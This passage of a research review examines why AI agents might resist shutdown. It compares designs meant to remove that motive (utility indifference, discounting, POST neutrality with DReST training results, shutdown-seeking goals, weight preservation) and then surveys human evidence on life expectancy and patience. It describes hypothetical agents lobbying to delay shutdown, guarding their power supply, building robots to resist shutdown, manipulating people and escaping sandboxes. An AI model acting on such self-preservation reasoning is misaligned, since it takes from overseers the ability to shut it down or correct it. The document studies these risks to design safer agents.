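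*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows why the compensation must be exact. In its simulation, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars per step. A petrol car earns the agent 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after the sixth step. In any step, the agent can build one car fewer and use the capacity to lobby for a delay. If each round of lobbying delays the press by 0.6 steps, the agent gives up 2 and gains about 6, so it lobbies.

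Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars built after the button press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5 and for an earlier one when it was 2.5, but did not lobby when it was exactly 2. Designers could hardly find the right value in advance for a more complicated agent, and if people chose it at the time of the press, the agent could lobby them about the value too. Armstrong's solution has the agent calculate the compensation itself when the button is pressed.

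The compensation also changes how the agent plans. Let p be the chance of a press before the next step, r the immediate reward and V′ the value of carrying on from the next step. An ordinary agent that gets nothing after shutdown values its position at r + γ(1 − p)V′. With compensation, a press is worth V′ as well, and the value becomes

r + γ[(1 − p)V′ + pV′] = r + γV′.

The chance of a press has dropped out of the agent's calculation, so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. With a time preference of 1% a year and a shutdown hazard of 10% a year, its horizon is 100 years instead of 9.1. The loop breaks at step 1 because the risk of shutdown no longer acts like a discount rate, but the agent starts with the longest horizon the loop could have produced, which an ordinary agent could reach only by making itself perfectly safe.

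This leads the indifferent agent to make some poor decisions. Suppose a project requires giving up one year's reward now and returns three years' reward twenty years later. The ordinary agent values the return at 0.33 years of reward and turns the project down. The indifferent agent values it at 2.5 and goes ahead, although it has only a 14% chance of still running when the reward arrives.

The long horizon also raises the value of protection against every danger the compensation doesn't cover. If the agent faces a further 5% annual hazard from power failures, compensation for the button lengthens its horizon from 6.3 to 16.7 years and makes a small permanent cut in the risk of power failure about seven times as valuable. If developers planned to cut the power if the button failed, the agent would have a strong reason to guard its power supply.

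In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues object that an indifferent agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. Holtman proved that an agent with his version of the design meets all five requirements in *Corrigibility*, including that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands. He also proved that the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of its safety layer. This result and the objection could both be true, since an agent can have reason to protect the rule that compensates it but no reason to repair a broken button. Holtman's proofs cover environments without forces strong enough to break the safety layer. He also cites his own later work on an agent that meets all the requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like.

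### Steep discounting and time limits

Developers could give an agent a high rate of pure time preference, ρ, which caps its horizon at 1/ρ. If the hazard is 10% a year, perfect safety would double the horizon when ρ is 10% but lengthen it by only a tenth when ρ is 100%. Steep discounting therefore weakens the loop at step 3, but nearly stops it only if ρ is several times the hazard.

Steep discounting doesn't remove the motive to avoid shutdown. Even at a ρ of 100%, the agent would give up as much as 0.91 years of reward to prevent an immediate shutdown. It also discounts harm, giving damage ten years away about 1/22,000 of the weight it gives immediate damage. So even if it cares about people, it will neglect the later effects of its actions on them.

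Developers rarely discount future rewards when they train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for these models set γ to 1. Many of these frameworks give a single reward at the end of a run, for example for a correct answer, so a success counts the same however long it took. If γ were 0.99, a success after 50 steps would keep 61% of its value and a success after 200 steps would keep 14%.

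*ProCredit* (2026) trained language models on multi-turn tasks and found that discounting shortened their runs at all three levels of difficulty. Shorter runs don't necessarily mean a shorter goal horizon, because a model that has learned to finish quickly could still have goals that extend decades ahead.

A time limit can stop the loop without making the agent accept a shutdown before the period ends. The researcher David Dalrymple has suggested giving an agent a goal that covers only a set period, after which it would prefer to shut down. Like the agent with a six-month goal described earlier, it would gain almost nothing by making itself safer in general. But if the goal covered 30 days and someone came to switch the agent off on the first day, it would stand to lose nearly 30 days of reward.

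Thornley and colleagues think a timer would help, but doubt that any period is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, raise a smaller difficulty. An agent that must produce a thousand paperclips might keep checking and adding to them forever, in case it has miscounted. A deadline should prevent this, but perhaps not if the agent is unsure what time it is. A deadline in the agent's goal also doesn't limit the machines it builds, because an agent that cares only about results before Friday has no reason to make its machines stop then.

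### Preferences only between lives of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences between two trajectories (roughly, possible lives of the agent) only if both are the same length. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. For example, an agent that wants paperclips would prefer a ten-day life with 50 paperclips to a ten-day life with 40. It would have no preference between either of these and a twenty-day life, however many paperclips the longer life contained.

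Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. He argues that this doesn't mean a POST agent would resist shutdown half the time, because a capable agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed lengths of life, only between actions that make each length more or less likely.

Thornley compares this to an ice cream shop that picks a customer's flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no favourite flavour wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the spin. Likewise, an agent with no preference between different lengths of life wouldn't give anything up to change its chances of each one. He calls this property neutrality and proves that it follows from POST and some further conditions that a competent agent should meet.

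In one of his examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown. If it allows the shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. A neutral agent instead compares lives of equal length. Allowing the shutdown gives it one paperclip rather than none if it stops early, and three rather than two if it survives, so it allows the shutdown.

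The argument requires that resisting shutdown involve some sacrifice. Thornley expects that it almost always will, since resistance takes time, energy or computing power. One exception he discusses is that an agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that was the best site. Developers could guard against such accidents by having several ways to shut the agent down.

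An agent might also treat having resisted shutdown and survived as evidence of its own power, and so expect more paperclips from a long life in which it resisted. Neutrality then doesn't determine whether it resists. Thornley argues that the agent would put hardly any effort into resisting, because surviving after a feeble effort would be even better evidence of power.

### How far ahead a neutral agent looks

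Neutrality doesn't determine how an agent should choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. Suppose it can add $1 to its user's bank account now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the $1 is better only if the agent is shut down before then. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected value but behaves as if it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown.

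During training, developers can set the chances of survival that the agent acts on by setting how much a dollar counts in lives of each length. The agent will choose the $3 if it acts as if it had a 50% chance of reaching the next step, and the $1 if it acts as if the chance were below one third. Its beliefs about its real chances can remain accurate because they don't affect its choice.

Neutrality+ therefore breaks the loop in two places. If developers train an agent with a ρ of 1% to act as if its shutdown hazard were always 10% a year, its horizon stays at 9.1 years even if the real hazard falls to zero, which breaks step 3. The agent also won't give up anything to lower the hazard, which breaks step 4. Utility indifference always gives the agent a long horizon. Thornley counts this difference as an advantage of POST, since indifferent agents will invest for the long term even when they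 will almost certainly have been shut down before the investment yields a return.

A fixed assumption about the chance of surviving to the next step can be badly wrong. An agent that acts as if it will probably reach the next step will choose $3 then over $1 now, even if its real chance of getting there is 1%. It will then earn 3 cents on average instead of $1.

The loop can also continue if the agent still protects itself from dangers other than shutdown. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that a neutral robot would still take care not to be hit by a car. In his example, a robot that crosses a busy road at once has a 50% chance of four steps of useful work and otherwise does none, while waiting gives it three steps for certain, so it waits.

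Such an agent can become more patient as accidents become less likely. In the earlier hardware example, greater patience gave an ordinary agent a reason to escape shutdown, but a neutral agent still wouldn't give anything up to avoid it.

Patience could matter more in a problem that Soares and colleagues called "managing the news". In Thornley's example, a coin toss will decide whether the agent can earn an extra $3 by surviving to the last step, and people will probably shut it down early if the $3 is available. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the $3 is available. The robot doesn't change what the agent earns in short lives, but it makes the profitable long lives more common, which raises average earnings in long lives from $2.50 to $3.33.

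A neutral agent would pay for this robot before the toss but would refuse to pay for resistance afterwards. If the extra reward were $30, the benefit would be ten times as large, so an agent that gives more weight to later rewards would pay more for such arrangements. Thornley thinks these arrangements are unlikely to cause serious trouble in practice, because an agent would have to find a way to bind itself in advance and spend resources doing so.

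### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues developed a training method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST, which gives an agent less reward for choosing a length of life it has already chosen often. They tested it in a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares. The grid held three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. A run ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best available coin was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

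The agent played 64 runs in a row. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earned it

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. If the first two runs were short, the first factor is 0.9 for another short run and 1.11 for a long one. The agent could not see or remember which lengths it had chosen, so it could not simply alternate. Its best strategy was to choose a length at random and then collect the best coin for that length.

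The researchers scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chose the same length, to 1, for an even split. DReST agents scored 0.99, and agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.20. The DReST agents collected 90% of the value available at the length they chose, compared with 94% for the others, so neutrality hardly affected how well they played within a run.

Dividing by m requires developers to know how much an agent could achieve in each length of life, which would be difficult outside a game. In another grid, the researchers left out this correction and varied the value of one coin. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 means the agent chose one length about 89% of the time.

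In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied DReST to neural networks and language models. In grids they had not seen before, the DReST networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality, while networks with ordinary training scored 0. The DReST networks were also 11% or 17% better at collecting coins for the length they chose, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

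The language models answered written questions about imaginary tasks. In training, they chose when they would be shut down and how good their work would be. After DReST training, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality on new tasks, compared with less than 0.06 after ordinary training.

A harder test measured whether the models would sacrifice quality to change their chances of shutdown. In one question, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of being shut down early and scoring 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late and scoring 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but both scores fall by 2. The trade raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse it. The table gives the share of answers in which the models accepted such a trade, first for the main test and then for a test in which the expected gain was small.

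| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary training | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model towards neutrality, but all four still accepted most of the trades in the main test, where a fully neutral model would accept none. The change doesn't seem to be mere randomness, because the DReST models still changed the chances of shutdown in at least 95% of their answers when doing so improved the work or left it no worse at either length.

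These figures come from an October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which corrected the paper's previous results. The earlier version reported near-perfect neutrality and found that DReST cut the average probability of accepting a trade from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in another. The researchers then found that the order of the options partly explained these results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, randomized the order and let the models reason before answering.

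### The price of neutrality

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents perform much worse. He compares a neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not paying. The tax-dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores that some actions would give it longer to work.

In Thorstad's example, an agent can press a button to extend a two-step game to five steps and collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one offered 1, the agent would collect 50.5 on average, and the number of coins it missed would grow without limit as the long game offered more. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't include this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same game length.

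In that example the length of the agent's life is certain, which Thornley doesn't expect to be true of agents in use. But one of his examples shows a larger loss when the length is uncertain. An agent can earn its user $1 legally, with a 1% chance of being shut down before the next step, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it survives, it earns another $100. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Stealing earns $3 on average, while the legal option earns $100 on average.

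Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing, then repeat the process for other faults. Developers would have to get only neutrality right the first time. That is an advantage over designs that need a well-chosen goal from the start, but it depends on people noticing each fault and being able to repair the damage.

The example also shows that threatening to shut down a neutral agent if it misbehaves won't deter it, since the agent ignores changes in its chances of being shut down. The threat won't deter an indifferent agent either, because that agent is compensated for shutdown. Developers who adopt either design would need other penalties for misbehaviour. Thornley suggests refusing to trade with agents that resist shutdown. This could affect a neutral agent because a life without trade would be worse than one of the same length with it.

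Thorstad believes shutdown resistance is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. His objection is strongest if he is right, because developers would then lose useful work for little extra safety. If the danger is greater, they might accept the loss and let people decide when an agent should have more time.

### Agents that want to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson suggest making shutdown an agent's only final goal and putting obstacles in the way of that goal. People would remove the obstacles once the agent had done enough useful work. Developers who worried that an agent might learn to hack could, for example, lock its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the agent learned to hack well enough, it would open the safe and shut itself down, and the developers would learn that it had the skill.

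In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer gives the agent a secondary goal of doing useful work for as long as it can't shut down. The agent would run inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one would be just weak enough for a dangerously capable agent to escape, with a simple shutdown button outside it. The outer one would be as strong as possible. Developers could also publish a web page that shuts the agent down if it visits, so that gaining unrestricted internet access would end its run.

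For such an agent, survival is at best a means to shutting down later, so step 4 fails, and threatening to shut it down would mean offering it what it wants. But the agent may still look far ahead, and its patience could be dangerous. Suppose it has one chance to shut itself down, and is 90% likely to succeed if it acts now but certain to succeed if it prepares first. With a time preference of 1% a year, it would prepare for up to 10.5 years. With a time preference of 100% a year, it would prepare for at most 38 days, and with none, for as long as it took.

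Conitzer similarly worries that an agent might delay its shutdown while it changed the world to make sure the shutdown would succeed. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent that tried to disempower people first would risk being stopped before it reached its goal, so trying to shut down directly would usually be more reliable. People who noticed a dangerous plan could also let the agent shut down. This works best if the agent wants to shut down permanently, because an agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it for good while it was off.

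Soares and colleagues objected that an agent of this kind would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is manageable. Thornley and colleagues are more doubtful, because the agent might misbehave on purpose, or do serious harm so that nobody could ever turn it back on.

Operators could also undermine the design. Conitzer points out that if a useful agent managed to shut itself down, they might restart it in a stronger sandbox. After several rounds, the agent might be able to do great damage but still be unable to reach its shutdown button. A system that had learned in training to complete every task might also put off its shutdown until it had finished its secondary task.

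### Making shutdown less of a loss

Developers can also reduce what an agent loses by shutting down, without changing its goals. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models after it retires them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who keeps them can run the same model again.

How much storing a model's weights weakens its motive to avoid shutdown depends on what the model wants. If it wants only that nobody destroys its weights, storage fully satisfies it. If it wants to go on working, storage helps only to the extent that it expects someone to run it again. Let s be the share of the value of continued operation that the model still expects to get after a shutdown, allowing for the delay and the chance that nobody restarts it. Its effective discount rate is then ρ + h(1 − s), by the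 same reasoning as for a system that expects a successor with its goal. The table uses a ρ of 1% and a shutdown hazard h of 10% a year.

| Value kept after shutdown (s) | Horizon (years) | Loss from an immediate shutdown (years of reward) | Value of permanently halving the hazard (years of reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| 90% | 50 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| 99% | 90.9 | 0.9 | 4.3 |

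The loss from an immediate shutdown falls slowly at first, because a model that expects to return has a more valuable future to lose. If it expects to keep half the value, its loss falls by less than a tenth, while its horizon nearly doubles. Permanent protection from shutdown also becomes more valuable. The last column assumes that this protection would still work after a restart, as a hidden copy or a lasting legal right might. A promise of revival therefore greatly weakens the motive to avoid shutdown only if the model is almost certain that people will keep the promise and that little will be lost in the meantime.

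Anthropic's commitment covers storing a model's weights, which is much easier to guarantee than running the model again in the future. If a model cares about results in the world, its stored weights do nothing to bring them about until someone uses them.

### The five designs compared

The last column refers to these steps of the feedback argument: (1) risk acts as a discount rate, (2) self-preservation lowers the risk, (3) later results count for more, and (4) survival becomes worth more.

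| Design | Does it remove the motive to avoid shutdown? | Does it keep the horizon short? | Where does it break the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes, for shutdowns that the compensation covers | No, the horizon is long from the start | Step 1 |
| Steep discounting or a time limit | No, but it limits what the agent will give up | Yes | Step 3 |
| POST with neutrality+ | Yes, if resisting requires a sacrifice and the agent can't commit itself in advance | Only if developers train it to act as if shutdown were likely | Steps 3 and 4 |
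| Shutdown as the goal | Yes, but the agent may do harm in order to shut down | No | Step 4 |
| Preserved weights | Only if storage is enough for the agent or it is almost sure of revival | No, the prospect of revival lengthens it | Nowhere for certain; near-certain revival weakens step 4 |

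## Evidence from people and rulers who expected to last longer

If the feedback argument holds for people, someone who expects to live longer should give later results more weight (step 3) and then do more to stay alive (step 4). Researchers can test step 3 by comparing people with different life expectancies or by following people whose prospects suddenly changed. Step 4 is harder to test because taking care of oneself also makes a person safer, so it is difficult to tell whether the care or the safety came first.

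### Life expectancy and patience

Sunde and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that those who can expect more years of life tend to be more patient. Each person chose five times between 100 euros today and a larger sum in a year, and rated how willing they were to give something up now for a greater benefit later. The researchers combined the answers into a patience score. They estimated each person's remaining years from United Nations life tables, based on country, age and sex. Among people of the same age, those with ten more expected years scored on average 16.3% of a standard deviation higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, that difference would move someone from the middle to just above 56% of people.

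Older people have fewer years left, so comparing their patience with that of younger people could confuse the effects of ageing with those of a shorter future. Sunde and colleagues avoided this by comparing age groups across countries. A 20-year-old has more years left than a 50-year-old in both the United States and South Africa, but the size of the gap differs between the two countries. If life expectancy affects patience, the gap in patience should differ too. This method controls for whatever people of the same age share everywhere and whatever all residents of a country share. In the raw figures, patience falls steadily with age. Once the researchers allowed for life expectancy, it rose until about 60 and then levelled off. Much of the decline may therefore come from having less time left.

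The association hardly changed when the researchers controlled for income, education, religion and language. It also appeared when they replaced remaining years with the chance of dying in the next year, which is closer to a hazard rate. Life expectancy at birth added no explanatory power, which suggests that people's current prospects matter more than the conditions they were born into. People with longer expected lives were no more altruistic, trusting or willing to take risks, though they were somewhat more inclined to return favours. One more expected year also went with a rise of about 1.2 percentage points in the share of people who had saved anything over the previous year.

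These results don't show that a longer life makes people more patient. The life expectancies come from life tables for whole age groups, so one person's patience has no effect on them. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether anyone's patience changed when their life expectancy did. Some other difference between age groups in different countries could also affect both patience and life expectancy. The association remained when Sunde and colleagues accounted for several such differences, including people's lifetime experience of economic development, democracy and political violence.

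The risk of death also accounts for little of people's discounting, as Tannira and Bettencourt reported, so it seems too small to produce such an effect by itself. In *Time is money*, Mell, Baumard and André (2019) cite data from 53 countries in which people discounted money by 46% over a year, while their average risk of dying in that year was 0.148%. If longer lives do make people more patient, they probably do so in some other way. People may be averse to a life that is both short and poor, as Bommier suggests, or they may work to become more patient, as Becker and Mulligan suggest.

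The loop also requires patience to lengthen life, and Sunde and colleagues found an indirect sign that it does. Over most of the range, people with fewer years left were less patient, but the pattern reversed among those with very few years left. This could happen if patient people look after themselves and so make up a growing share of the survivors. The researchers simulated a population in which each lost year of life expectancy reduced patience by the amount they had estimated, and more patient people were less likely to die. They found a very similar reversal. However, they assumed this survival advantage rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only that such an advantage would fit the data.

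A smaller study found a different pattern. Chao, Szrek and colleagues (2009), in *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*, questioned 175 people in townships around Durban, South Africa, where AIDS was killing many young adults. They asked each person to estimate their chance of being alive in a year and to make nine hypothetical choices, such as between 54 rand today and 80 rand in 30 days. The table shows how steeply people discounted the later sums.

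| Stated chance of surviving the year | Number of people | Average discount rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 36 | 6.3% |
| 70–80% | 48 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 24 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 67 | 4.4% |

People who thought they might well die discounted the future most, as step 3 predicts. But people who were certain of surviving discounted it more than those who had some doubt. After allowing for age, health, education and other differences, Chao and colleagues found the least discounting among people who put their chance of survival at about 80%. Discounting followed a similar U-shape with physical health, and age by itself made no significant difference. Chao and colleagues suggested that healthy people might want to spend while they can still enjoy it, but had no explanation for why people who felt sure to survive were impatient.

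Unreliable answers may explain part of the puzzle. More than a third of the sample said they were certain to survive the year, despite living in a place with high mortality, so many may have answered "100%" out of optimism or haste. The discount rates are also far too high to reflect mortality directly. The average person reported an 82% chance of surviving the year, which implies a risk of death of about 0.05% a day, but discounted the future at 4% a day.

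The two studies' findings conflict at both extremes. Sunde and colleagues found that people with very little time left were more patient than expected, while Chao and colleagues found that people who felt safe were less patient than expected. The study by Sunde and colleagues deserves more weight because it covers far more people and doesn't rely on their own guesses about survival. But Chao and colleagues measured people's beliefs about their chances of survival, and an agent acts on such beliefs.

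### When life expectancy changed

Better evidence comes from events that changed how long people could expect to live. Most of these studies measured investment, especially in schooling, rather than how people traded money now against money later. Investment is still relevant to the feedback argument, which requires only that safer agents do more for the sake of later results. But as in Galama and van Kippersluis's theory, a longer life can make education more worthwhile without any change in time preference.

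Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder that shortens life expectancy and usually appears in middle age. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people with and without the mutation who had started with the same risk. Carriers, who may learn their status from a genetic test or from their first symptoms, completed less education and job training. The researchers estimated that a 10% shorter life expectancy reduces college attendance by about 10%, an elasticity of about 1.

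This comes close to an experiment because chance determines who inherits the mutation. Its main weakness is that the disease might make studying harder even at an early stage, so a shorter expected life may not account for the whole difference. The education results also don't show whether carriers became less patient in general or only saw less point in a long education.

In Sri Lanka, the share of births in which the mother died fell from 1.8% to 0.5% between 1946 and 1953, as the government opened clinics, trained midwives and provided free ambulances. With about five births per woman, the earlier rate meant a lifetime risk of roughly 9%. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, used this fall to study schooling. Maternal deaths occur after people have finished school, so girls could expect to live longer but were no healthier while at school.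 Boys' own risk did not change, so they served as a comparison group.

Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney asked whether girls' education had risen faster than boys' in the districts where maternal deaths fell most. Comparing across districts, years and sexes rules out many other explanations, such as a new school that served both boys and girls. The fall in maternal deaths added 1.5 years to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65. It also raised girls' schooling by 0.17 years and their literacy rate by one percentage point. Each extra year of life expectancy therefore went with about 0.11 more years of school.

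The study has no data on what families believed about the risk. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney thought people would have noticed that such a large and visible danger had nearly disappeared. Their theoretical model shows why schooling is a poor measure of patience. In the model, a family with a fixed discount rate still gives a daughter more schooling when her risk of dying in childbirth falls.

A study in Malawi did measure beliefs. HIV had infected about 15% of the country's adults at its peak in the late 1990s. In June 2004 the government began offering free drug treatment at nine clinics, and by the end of 2010 nearly 300 provided it. In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment in Malawi*, Baranov and Kohler followed people who lived within 15 kilometres of a clinic, before and after treatment arrived. They compared changes among those near the clinic with changes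 among those further away.

Living half as far away, which for the average person meant about 6 kilometres closer, raised the share of people with any savings by 10 percentage points, their children's schooling by 0.3 years, and people's estimates of their own life expectancy by 6 years. Saving and schooling rose about as much among people without HIV, who did not need the drugs but now had less to fear from a future infection. Earnings did not rise, and people spent no more on seed and fertiliser, which pay off within a season. This suggests that people were looking further ahead and not simply becoming richer, though Baranov and Kohler could not rule out some effect from better mental health.

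Part of the gain in schooling came from parents expecting to live longer themselves. To isolate the effect of a child's own life expectancy, the researchers used the difference in how much treatment changed it for boys and girls. They estimated that each extra year of a child's life expectancy added about 0.1 years of school, very close to the figure for Sri Lanka. The effect on saving is more surprising, because in theory it could go either way. People have reason to save more if they expect a longer old age, but less if they expect to work for longer.

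A later experiment in Malawi shows how easily a change in behaviour can be mistaken for a longer horizon. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024) reports on the experiment, which involved people aged 45 and over. In surveys between 2006 and 2018, this age group put their chance of living another five years at 46–58% on average, when life-table estimates were 83–87%. In 2017 the researchers randomly chose some participants to watch videos explaining that Malawians now live longer and to receive survival statistics for their own age and sex.

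A year later, these participants took fewer sexual risks. Among them, 6.4% had several partners and did not use condoms, compared with 7.6% of the others, and 36.1% abstained, compared with 33.3%. They had become more optimistic about the survival of other people, including those with HIV, but had not changed their expectations of their own survival. A longer horizon therefore does not seem to explain the change, although people who expect to live longer do have more reason to avoid infection. The participants seem to have concluded that more potential partners were carrying the virus, which made casual sex more dangerous.

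If Ciancio and colleagues had recorded only behaviour, their results would have looked like evidence for step 4. The same caution applies to *Mortality risk information and health seeking behavior during an epidemic*, which reports that the information programme later increased vaccination against COVID-19, a disease nobody foresaw when the programme ran. Vaccination is clearly self-protective, but the paper partly attributes the increase to the time staff spent building rapport with participants, so greater trust in health workers could be part of the reason.

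### Dangers people can and cannot control

In Sri Lanka and Malawi, governments made people safer. The feedback argument also requires agents to make themselves safer, so it matters whether people can control the dangers they face. In *The behavioural constellation of deprivation* (2017), the behavioural scientists Gillian Pepper and Daniel Nettle argued that poorer people face more risks that they cannot control, such as dangerous work or polluted air. These risks make people less likely to collect later rewards, which gives them reason to favour the present. They may then take less care over risks they can control, such as smoking, which puts them in even more danger.

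Pepper and Nettle tested part of this idea in three experiments, reported in *Out of control mortality matters* (2014). They prompted people to think about risks of early death, then let them choose fruit or chocolate as a reward. Prompts about risks beyond people's control affected how many chose the healthier option, but prompts about controllable risks did not. Choosing a snack is very different from making a lifelong plan, so the experiments show only that whether a risk is controllable can influence a decision.

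The loop can run only on dangers that people can control, but a fall in dangers they can't control can start it by making it more worthwhile to protect themselves against the others. Ciancio and colleagues report that the economist Emily Oster found evidence of this. People tend to take fewer sexual risks where HIV is more common, and the reduction is larger in places with less malaria or fewer maternal deaths. This is the spillover between dangers that Dow and colleagues described, and it supports step 4 more directly than the studies of schooling do.

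Many real dangers fall between the two kinds. A Sri Lankan woman in 1945 could do little about the lack of hospitals, but once the government had built them, she could reduce the danger of childbirth by giving birth in one. The share of women who gave birth in a clinic or hospital rose from 20% in 1945 to 55% in 1960.

Being able to control a danger can also make people less patient at first. Mell and colleagues built an evolutionary model in which an organism can invest its resources in growth, which makes it more productive and less likely to die, or spend them on reproduction. An adult's value in this model is its productivity p multiplied by its life expectancy s, the same as V = u/h with no time preference. The organism should keep growing until one more unit of growth adds exactly one unit to this value:

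p′s + ps′ = 1,

where p′ and s′ are the gains in productivity and life expectancy from that unit. A longer life makes extra productivity more valuable, and higher productivity makes a longer life more valuable, as in the loop.

While the organism is still growing, however, the later it receives resources, the later it becomes safer and more productive. It should therefore prefer a small amount now to a larger amount later, even if it is certain to receive whichever it chooses. Someone sleeping on the street has the same reason to want money for a room tonight. As the organism grows, each further investment achieves less, so it loses less by waiting.

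Mell and colleagues' model and the feedback argument both predict that safer people will be more patient. But in the model, people become patient because they have already made the most useful improvements, so they have less reason to invest in further ones, whereas the feedback argument predicts that they will have more. A link between safety and patience, like the one Sunde and colleagues found, is consistent with both. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether people who had become safer went on to spend more or less on protection.

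Poverty may also explain the link, because dangerous places tend to be poor. Each year about ten million Americans take out payday loans at annual interest rates of around 400%. In *The desperation threshold*, Du Buisson de Courson (2026) points out that the risk of dying in the few weeks before repayment is far too small to explain this. He suggests that people discount the future most when they are close to the line between meeting and not meeting their basic needs. One more dollar today might be enough to meet those needs, whereas by next month they could be well above the line or far below it, where a dollar would matter less. People slightly above the line should be especially patient, since their needs are secure for now but might not be later.

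In the Malawi study, people near the clinics saved more and kept their children in school longer, although their earnings had not risen. This is evidence against poverty as the full explanation for why people in danger seem short-sighted. If it were, making them safer without making them richer should have little effect.

### Secure and insecure rulers

Rulers are a closer parallel to the agent in the feedback argument, because many of them work hard to lower their own risk of removal. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a secure autocrat takes a longer view than an insecure one, and that his subjects benefit. He compared roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a bandit who settles in one place and taxes the same people every year. The settled bandit has a reason to protect property and leave people enough to invest, because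 he can tax the results later. If he expects to lose power soon, he has reason to behave like a roving bandit.

Suppose a ruler can either seize an estate worth 100 or collect 8 a year in tax from it for as long as he rules. If he has a time preference of 1% a year and a 10% annual risk of losing power, the value formula puts the future tax at 73, so he seizes the estate. If his risk falls to 5%, the tax is worth 133 and he leaves the estate alone. The two options are equal at a risk of 7%. Olson added that a king who cares about his heirs will look beyond his own reign, like other agents whose goals can outlast them.

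Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer, Stephen Knack and Olson tested the claim in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996) by comparing how well countries protected property and enforced contracts. One of their measures was the share of a country's money that people held in banks and other institutions instead of cash, since the safety of a deposit depends on whether contracts are enforced. Among autocracies, these rights were stronger where the ruler had been in power longer. Long-established democracies also protected them well, but new democracies did not.

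This fits Olson's claim, but past years in power are a doubtful measure of future ones. A ruler who has survived for twenty years may have good reason to feel secure, or he may be old and near the end of his rule. The cause could also run the other way, because a ruler who respects property makes fewer enemies and so may last longer. The loop predicts effects in both directions, so the correlation fits it but can't show that security came first.

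The political scientist Joseph Wright came closer to measuring expectations in *To Invest or Insure?* (2008), by estimating how likely each authoritarian regime was to fall. He found that foreign aid was associated with faster economic growth under dictators who could expect to stay in power, but not under those with short horizons. He argued that secure dictators invest the money, while insecure ones use it to protect themselves. His claim about secure dictators agrees with Olson, but his claim about insecure ones is a problem for step 4, because it means that the rulers in the most danger spend the most on survival.

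In *The dictator effect* (2015), Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that economic growth tended to decline the longer a leader stayed in office, and that the effect was stronger in dictatorships. They suggested that long-serving dictators become more short-sighted and more interested in enriching themselves. This is the opposite of what Olson's claim implies, although, as in the 1996 study, years in office are an uncertain guide to how long a ruler expects to stay in power.

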